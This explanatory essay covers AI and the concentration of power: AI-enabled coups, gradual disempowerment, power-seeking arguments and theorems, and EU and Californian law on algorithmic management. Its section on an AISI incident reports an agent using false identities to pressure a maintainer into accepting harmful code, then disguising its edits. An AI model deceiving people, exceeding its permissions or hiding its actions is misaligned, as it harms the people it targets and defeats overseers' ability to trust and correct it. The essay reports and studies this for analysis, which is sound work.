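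Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies train their models to refuse to help with a coup. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse such help even to Anthropic. But the people who can retrain a model may be able to remove its refusals, and there are far fewer of these people than there were managers. The safeguard is therefore much stronger if several independent bodies can check what these people do.

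A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a coup leader would have to trust the machines to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. Machines with goals of their own could then keep the power. The commenter adds that a successful coup would be reassuring in one way, because machines able to take over a country would have handed it to the person who asked.

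### Power that drifts away from everyone

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people's work and participation. A government funded by income tax needs citizens with incomes, and an army needs recruits. If machines take over the work and the fighting, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if AI improves gradually and no system is hostile.

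States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for governments that need their people less. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil wealth hinders democracy, in part because a government with oil revenue can tax its citizens less and so owes them less. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while a government still depends on its people may therefore survive after that dependence ends.

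*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic part of this process as a chain of events. Capable AI spreads widely and people lose paid work, so they can no longer afford basic necessities. No single system causes the harm, and nobody has to intend it. Most of the remedies therefore come late in the chain, such as managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met.

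Power could drift away from everyone even if machines always have owners, because competition can leave an owner with little real choice. Suppose an owner's software recommends closing the depot that employs most of a small town, and he overrules it. His costs rise, a rival who follows the software takes his customers, and he may lose the firm. By the four tests his software is a delegate, and he can cancel any of its orders, but he can't afford to cancel many. His rivals are in the same position. None of them can change it alone, but a government could by setting rules for all of them.

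*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people lose their influence gradually, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI continues to progress without interruption in the meantime. That progress might be interrupted, because people who lose their incomes buy less, and they may strike, riot or vote for a government that taxes the machines. AI also depends on chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, which work badly in a society in turmoil.

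Defenders of the gradual account can reply that a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, so people who wait until they have lost their jobs will no longer be able to strike effectively. Voting doesn't depend on anyone's labour, so it should remain effective for longer, provided that governments continue to hold fair elections and carry out the results. The scenario is therefore most plausible in countries where people already had little control over their government.

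### Machines that seek power

Machines could help a leader stage a coup, or make people unnecessary, while obeying every order. A much older worry is that machines might start commanding people on their own initiative. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. It differs from the human love of power because the machine need not enjoy commanding anyone.

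Influence over people would help a machine pursue very different goals, whether curing a disease or measuring how fast people walk. People control money, electricity, computers and permission to use them, so a system that can direct people can get all of these. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for a machine to obtain human labour. A machine might also seek wider social influence, for example by swaying politics or weakening the institutions that could stop it.

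Carlsmith set out the argument as six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
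| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

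These probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result depends heavily on judgements that nobody can make precisely. For example, if he had put the chance that safe systems are difficult to build at 80% instead of 40%, the result would have doubled.

A faulty goal doesn't always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but in certain storms supplies only one. This may do serious harm, but the system is not trying to gain control of anything. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped engineers from taking the grid back.

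Carlsmith also considers whether training could produce systems that pursue faulty goals but never consider seizing power. He thinks this is possible, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. But such a system would have to understand how useful power is and still consistently ignore it when making plans. It might also learn from the penalties only to avoid getting caught.

An OpenAI experiment provides a simple example of instrumental convergence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The players learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place, since controlling the blocks helped with both goals. However, the players gained power over objects in a game and had no people to influence.

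### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea a mathematical form. It uses a standard model in which an agent moves between situations, called states, and collects a reward in each. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a reward to every state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

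Turner and colleagues defined the power an agent has in state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step. In this sense, an agent has more power if it is better able to achieve a wide range of goals.

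Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of that state's reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of the two rewards. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with those nine states. Each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is the best choice for only about one reward function in ten. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for many environments where the agent can shut down or be destroyed, showing that for most reward functions, an optimal agent keeps more options available.

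The theorems are about optimal agents, whereas real AI systems learn imperfect behaviour through training. Turner and colleagues left that gap for future work and made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. Their definition of power also differs from social power, because an agent alone in a maze can count as very powerful.

An optimal agent does not always prefer the state with more power. Turner's later work *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability only 1/3. The state with more power may not be on the best route to the agent's goal. A traveller can reach more towns from the central station than from her local bus stop, but she has no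 reason to go to the station if the bus goes straight to her destination.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals. It also requires that agents would pursue power, and that many would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

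He had already criticised the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He now points out that Turner and colleagues mainly support a claim about agents resisting shutdown, which falls far short of taking over the world. He also thinks a designer could exploit their way of counting options. If shutdown led to a large network of harmless states, where the agent could count sheep in many different ways but never leave, most reward functions would favour shutdown. If a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

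Thorstad's most important objection is to the word "most", because what is true of most possible sets of values isn't necessarily likely. Suppose he gives helping an old woman across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a man who would rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, most ways of rearranging the numbers describe criminals. That doesn't make it likely that he would have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either.

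This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as forecasts. Whether machines will seek power then depends on what training produces, which the theorems do not cover. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a model's answer to an ethics question is weak evidence of what an agent will do many steps into a difficult task.

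### The maintainer who refused

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which agents had behaved much worse. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models worked on a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

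In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several false identities it had created to press one of them to approve its change. After someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm in the real world.

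Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. The agent pressured the maintainer because it needed their approval. The case is a small, real example of how influence over a person can be useful for an unrelated goal.

Parts of the test may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people, and AISI can't be certain how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

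The incident is also far from the catastrophe that Thorstad doubts. AISI had set the goal, so under the four tests the agent was a delegate that exceeded its permission. It sought one person's approval for one change. But the case weakens the reassurance he takes from GPT-4o's answer. AISI says that explicit instructions against such behaviour had not previously seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend.

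The maintainer was in the position Hume and La Boétie described, since the agent could not succeed without a person's cooperation. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the project had let software approve changes, the result would have depended on how that software responded to pressure. Machines might also help one another. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

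### Whether institutions will hand over power so quickly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will gain this much power soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades. Organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a new technology, and they are especially slow to adopt it where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. People decide what even a very capable system can control, and they can insist that it be shown to work on minor tasks first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

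Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Robots still compete with people on cost in only a tiny share of work, and Albania's AI minister does not appear to have awarded any tenders. The maintainer also defeated a very capable agent with ordinary caution.

But AISI itself had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. AISI specialises in these dangers, so a busy employer will probably do no better. Firms can also delegate command sooner than most physical work, and managers who consult chatbots about dismissals are already doing so.

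Slow adoption would make a sudden AI-enabled coup less likely, because rivals and courts would have time to respond. It would do much less to address the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is already slow. For them, it matters more whether people can still reverse each step.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations to make it safe would itself concentrate power. If only three companies may run the most capable models, a government or an insider has only three companies to capture. Wider access may therefore reduce the risk of a coup, but it also gives dangerous tools to more people.

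### Capable agents for ordinary people

Delegation could spread power if ordinary people have agents too. A driver who has lost her account usually has no equivalent of the lawyers, accountants and researchers a rich company can hire. An agent could record every ride she was offered, find any rule the company broke and write her appeal. Pickers could use one to collect evidence that a conveyor belt, rather than idleness, caused their slow hours.

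Whether this would change the balance depends on whether AI adds to each side's effort or multiplies it. Suppose a worker's chance of winning a dispute equals her share of the two sides' total effort. She can put in one unit and the company 100, so her chance is 1/101, or about 1%. If AI gives each side another 100 units, her chance rises to 101/301, or about 34%. But if AI makes each side 100 times as productive, she puts in 100 units against the company's 10,000, and her chance is still about 1%.

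AI agents could plausibly strengthen either individuals or the richer organizations they face. If a tribunal limits each side to one hearing and 20 pages, a company can't use a thousand agents to overwhelm an individual, and a single good agent helps that person a lot. In an advertising campaign or a search for loopholes, the side that can pay for more computing will probably keep its advantage. A better argument also helps only when someone has to listen. A pedestrian can send an excellent complaint about a patrol robot to an authority that is free to ignore it.

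She also depends on whoever supplies the agent. If a company can retrain it, read its records or cut off her access, the company has power over her even while the agent helps her. She can avoid some of this by running a model she can download on her own computer, though these tend to be less capable than the best models.

Agents could also help people act together. For example, drivers who want to raise fares by logging off together have to trust one another. If each driver had an agent that confirmed when the others had logged off, and put her back online if too few did, she would risk much less by joining in. This would work only until the company could replace the drivers with self-driving cars.

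## Whether a machine's commands can be legitimate, and what the law requires

A company that can direct thousands of people through software has power over them, but not necessarily the right to command them. Philosophers who study that right have mostly had parliaments, judges and employers in mind. To apply their theories to software, we first have to decide whose command a worker follows when her instructions come from a machine.

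### Whose command it is

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a command as an instruction for which the speaker offers no reason except his own will. On this view, a traffic light commands nobody because it has no will. A driver who stops at a red light obeys the road authority, which decided what red means and can fine her for ignoring it.

A delegate is a harder case than a traffic light because no person chose the particular order. When warehouse software cuts a picker's time limit to 36 seconds, it may do so without any manager knowing. But the firm decided in advance that pickers must follow the software's instructions, so it is reasonable to treat each instruction as the firm's own. Otherwise a firm could escape responsibility for an order by not reading it. Air Canada made a similar argument in a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, after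 its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how others ought to behave. Instructions from warehouse software can meet this condition because the firm presents them as its own view. A self-directed machine commander doesn't act for a firm, so its orders could have authority only if the machine had views of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can. Its de facto authority doesn't depend on whether it has views, because staff will follow an order they believe comes from their employer.

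### When following orders helps the person who follows them

Raz set out the best-known modern account of legitimate authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calling it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. On this account, someone normally has legitimate authority over a person if following their directives would help her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. Those reasons include her duties as well as her interests.

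A system that dispatches ambulances may pass this test. Suppose crew 1 is four minutes from patient A and six from patient B, while crew 2 is seven minutes from A and 20 from B. If crew 1 goes to the nearer patient, B waits 20 minutes. The system sends crew 1 to B and crew 2 to A, so nobody waits longer than seven minutes. Crew 1's reason for being on the road is to help patients in general, and it does so better by following the order, even if leaving the nearer patient to crew 2 looks like a mistake from the cab.

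Raz also thought that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it rests on. The system's order already reflects the fact that A is nearer to crew 1. If the crew weighs that fact again when deciding whether to obey, it counts the fact twice and will reject some good orders.

The system's authority has limits even here. Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones, which a person can spot without redoing the whole calculation. An ambulance crew that finds a bridge on its route under water knows the route is wrong and can disregard it without working out where every other ambulance is. The system's skill at dispatching also gives it no authority over how a paramedic treats a patient, since she probably knows more about that. Raz added that for some decisions, such as whom to marry, making the choice oneself matters more than choosing correctly.

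A rating system that cuts workers' shifts will often do worse. Suppose a food-delivery app offers fewer shifts to any courier whose average falls to 4.6 stars out of five. If restaurants forget an item in one order in ten, and those customers give the courier one star, her average can't rise above 4.6, however well she works. The courier has reasons to deliver carefully and to earn a living, but trying to satisfy the app doesn't help her do either. She could perhaps raise her score by refusing to collect from certain restaurants, but that wouldn't help the customers.

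In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled on a real system of this kind, which Deliveroo had used to give riders with better records earlier access to shifts. A rider who cancelled late lost standing whatever the reason. The court found this discriminatory because the system treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who simply failed to turn up. Deliveroo could have recorded riders' reasons, so the fault was in what it chose to measure rather than in its use of software.

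An employer might answer that a courier who signed a contract has a reason to follow its rules, including bad ones. This is partly right, but if her reason comes only from the contract, the rating system's merits add nothing to its authority. The strength of her reason then depends on whether she had a real choice about signing.

### What accuracy leaves out

Even if the ambulance system always found the best assignment, the crews might still object to taking orders from it. Several philosophers have explained why in different ways.

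The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may live well, but only while the master stays kind, so the slave has reason to flatter him. If the ambulance company can change its system overnight to give the worst shifts to crews who complain, it dominates them in Pettit's sense, and making the software more accurate would not change that. The crews need a way to contest the company's decisions in a court or another body the company doesn't control.

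In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the American philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that the wrong in being commanded lies in being inferior to another person. A storm can confine someone to her house without making her its inferior. A self-directed machine with no person behind it might therefore escape an objection that applies to a human foreman. But employers' software has owners. A warehouse picker who takes orders from it is still below those owners, and she may be less able to speak to them than to a foreman. Kolodny thinks a hierarchy is less objectionable under some conditions, such as when its scope is limited and when superiors are accountable to those below them. A worker therefore needs a named employer who has to answer to her.

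In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher examined government through algorithms, which he called algocracy. He built on David Estlund's argument that people may reasonably reject rule by experts, even if the experts know best, because not everyone can accept their claim to know best. Danaher thought complex software made the problem worse, since even officials may not understand how it reaches its results. People could lose both their understanding of public decisions and their part in making them.

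He considered keeping such software out of government, but that could mean giving up benefits such as faster ambulances. He also considered having people review its decisions, but the reviewers might not understand them. He doubted that either would succeed. His pessimism seems excessive for simple systems. The Polish job centres' program was a table of points that anyone could have understood if the ministry had published it. An explanation would have helped a great deal, although it would not have given the unemployed any say in the points.

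The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar asks what people use power for, how they use it and who has the right to use it. Accuracy bears mainly on the first question. Lazar argues that those who hold power through software owe explanations to the wider community as well as to the individuals they affect. A driver who learns why an app closed her account knows only her own case, so she can't tell whether the app closes immigrants' accounts more often. Regulators or unions would need the figures for all drivers to find that out.

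### Human bosses fail too

None of these objections shows that a human boss would be better. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that most employers in the United States already govern their staff with very little accountability. They can give orders and punish disobedience, while workers have hardly any say in the rules. American law lets most employers dismiss people for almost any reason or none. Anderson's examples include Apple, which made shop staff queue unpaid while it searched their bags, and Walmart, which treated casual conversation on duty as "time theft".

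Software could improve on a foreman who acts on grudges, because a written rule that applies to everyone is easier to inspect and free of personal dislike. But software can also enforce petty rules more thoroughly than any foreman.

Anderson discusses four remedies: the ability to leave, the rule of law, basic rights that an employer can't override, and a say in how the workplace is run. All four are useful whether a person or a program chose the order. Recent laws have drawn on some of them but put more weight on whether a human took part in the decision.

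| Law | Whom it protects | When it applies | What an employer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose personal data an organisation in the EU uses | Since May 2018 | Let software give minor orders, and make major decisions with its help if a person really reviews them |
| Platform Work Directive | People in the EU who work through digital platforms | From 2 December 2026, once their country has passed a law | Let software assign jobs, rate workers and calculate pay |
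| AI Act, employment rules | Workers and job applicants in the EU | From 2 December 2027 | Use AI to hire, assign, rate and dismiss, if people can oversee it |
| SB 947 | Employees in California | From 1 July 2027 | Let software hire, schedule and set the pace, and dismiss on its advice once a person has confirmed it |

### Decisions by software alone

The oldest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where an organisation relies on a contract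 or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A single order to fetch an item within 36 seconds is unlikely to be significant enough to count, though dismissal plainly is. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police work, allowing automated decisions if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including human intervention. A government that wanted patrol robots to order people home could therefore try to pass such a law.

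A firm could try to get around the word "solely" by having a clerk approve everything the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the weekly list of slow workers in the warehouse example could count as a decision if supervisors nearly always followed it. But the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court might treat an employer's own list differently.

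The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that talks with the European Parliament could not start until its members had agreed theirs.

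### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

Courts in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, have examined closely whether a human review was real. Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two employees on a risk team then had to agree before the company permanently closed a driver's account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this description of the process and found "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

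A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). This ruling shows little about what a real review involves, because Uber did not appear in court to defend itself.

The drivers who had lost in March appealed. In April 2023 the court of appeal decided that, in most of their cases, Uber had not shown that its employees' review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of these employees talking to a driver after a first warning and basing their decision on that conversation. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that three of the four drivers won on this point. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing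 the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The ruling put little weight on the number of reviewers. Two people who look at the same fraud alert and never hear from the driver may repeat the software's mistake. A driver could explain that he took a long detour because of a closed road, which might not be in the software's data. An interview gives the reviewer information that could change the outcome, and it leaves evidence that a court can examine later. It doesn't guarantee a fair review, because the reviewer may already have made up his mind.

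The court also ordered Uber and its rival Ola to explain their automated decisions, including the factors involved and roughly how much weight each carried. The companies could not use trade secrets to justify withholding everything. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, notes that drivers had asked about passenger matching, fare setting and suspected fraud, and that the court granted most of their requests.

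Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to decisions that software makes alone. A firm that adds a genuine reviewer no longer has to explain the software under this provision, even if the software supplied nearly all the reasons for the decision. The worker then has someone who can correct mistakes, but she loses information that could have helped her point them out.

ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, reports that in October 2023 the district court found Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation they had won in court. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total covered 146 days. According to the union, Uber had described only the human review that the court of appeal had already dismissed as symbolic.

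In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority followed with a much larger fine against Uber, of €824.99 million. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) states that no human took part when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that Uber would appeal. Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and the case also covered fraud suspensions between 2018 and 2022.

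Suspensions and dismissals are the easier cases because each happens at a definite moment and has an obvious effect. Drivers are now testing whether the law also covers routine decisions. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) describes a collective action, filed under Dutch law, over the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates their work. Uber rejects the claims. If the drivers win, human review will be hard to provide because nobody can check every fare before a driver accepts the ride.

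### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) covers companies like Uber. It requires that any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or to do the worker similar harm, be "taken by a human being". This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform must also give written reasons for such a decision and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

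The directive addresses reviewers' fear of blame, which is one reason they defer to machines. The people who oversee a platform's software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This should make overriding less risky, though it doesn't give them more time.

The law also addresses the employer's accountability. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that those facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making, whatever the contract calls the relationship. An app's orders therefore count as evidence that the company behind it is an employer. However, courts have not always been willing to treat whole groups of workers as employees. In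 January 2026 the Amsterdam court of appeal declined to do so for all Uber drivers (Eurofound, 2026).

Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, track them off duty, or try to predict whether they will join a union. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing their systems, which gives workers some of the voice that Anderson recommends.

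A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for passing them. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed theirs, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had also passed its law by the deadline, bringing the total to four. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already gave platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

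Delay matters because a worker generally can't use a directive against a private company until her country has turned it into law. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in turning a directive on whistleblowers into law.

Late laws may also be uneven across countries. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes a Polish draft that would go beyond the directive's minimum by letting the labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees. In Czechia, by contrast, Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the government will use the directive to weaken labour law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

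Many people who take orders from software work for firms that aren't platforms. According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform provides services at a customer's request, at least partly online, and uses automated systems to organise individuals' paid work. A courier company may well qualify, but an ordinary warehouse or Mona's café in Stockholm probably doesn't.

### The AI Act's employment rules

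The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of workplaces. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate staff, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. As Digital Policy Alert records, Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May on new fixed dates, and the employment rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

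From then on, employers must tell workers before putting such a system into use, and must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Makers must design the systems so that those people can disregard or reverse the output. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But it doesn't require a person to make each decision, so an employer can comply even if its supervisors accept every recommendation.

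The Act partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified. The proposal he examined in 2023 gave the people affected no right to an explanation, but the final text does. That right extends to decisions a person makes based on a high-risk system's output, so adding a human reviewer does not remove it.

The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Polish job centres' points table would probably fall outside the Act despite its power over the unemployed. The GDPR would still apply to it, since Article 22 doesn't depend on the type of software.

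The AI Act bans very few workplace uses of AI outright. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI that infers employees' emotions, unless it serves medical or safety purposes. California will have a similar ban from January 2027.

### California's two attempts

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act". *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom agreed unregulated software could harm workers but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad". He objected to requiring firms to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a limit on using customer ratings as the main data for employment decisions, because it might stop firms from rewarding their best workers.

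On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier version would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and job assignments, and protected independent contractors. The new law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees, so it does not protect most Uber drivers in California.

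The law bans employers from relying "solely" on software but lets them rely "primarily" on it if a person corroborates the result, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The employer can't use a result that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, and must then tell the worker that it relied primarily on software. The law doesn't define "primarily", so firms will be tempted to decide that their software was only one consideration among several.

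National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of how corroboration could help. Software flags an employee as often absent, but her file shows that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against her. The check works because the file contains information the software missed.

However, the law lets the reviewer rely on the same data the software used. If a scanner log shows 48 idle minutes, a manager could open the log, see the same figure and treat the result as corroborated without asking the worker whether her conveyor belt had stopped. California doesn't require the reviewer to talk to the worker, although in Amsterdam a conversation with the driver distinguished a real review from a symbolic one.

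Luna's shop is in San Francisco, so the law would apply to a similar dismissal there from July 2027. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, already had people review Luna's recommendation and carry it out. The lab might also deny that it relied primarily on Luna, since its staff had hinted at the answer they wanted. This law would not stop Luna from hiring people without telling them that it was an AI, or from ordering them back to the shop.

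### Rules about the orders themselves

Human review is well suited to dismissals, which are fairly rare and leave time for someone to check the facts. It can't do much about software that issues 18,000 orders an hour. For orders like these, a law can limit what is allowed, whether a person or a program chooses them.

California has had a law of this kind for warehouses since 2022. Employers must give workers a written description of any quota, and may not enforce one that keeps them from taking their breaks or using the toilet. The law applies whether or not software set the quota, and even if a manager approved it. In 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon denied having fixed quotas, as it did to the Senate committee. The commissioner believed the law was meant to prevent the kind of system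 Amazon used, in which workers could be disciplined for missing a target that nobody had told them about.
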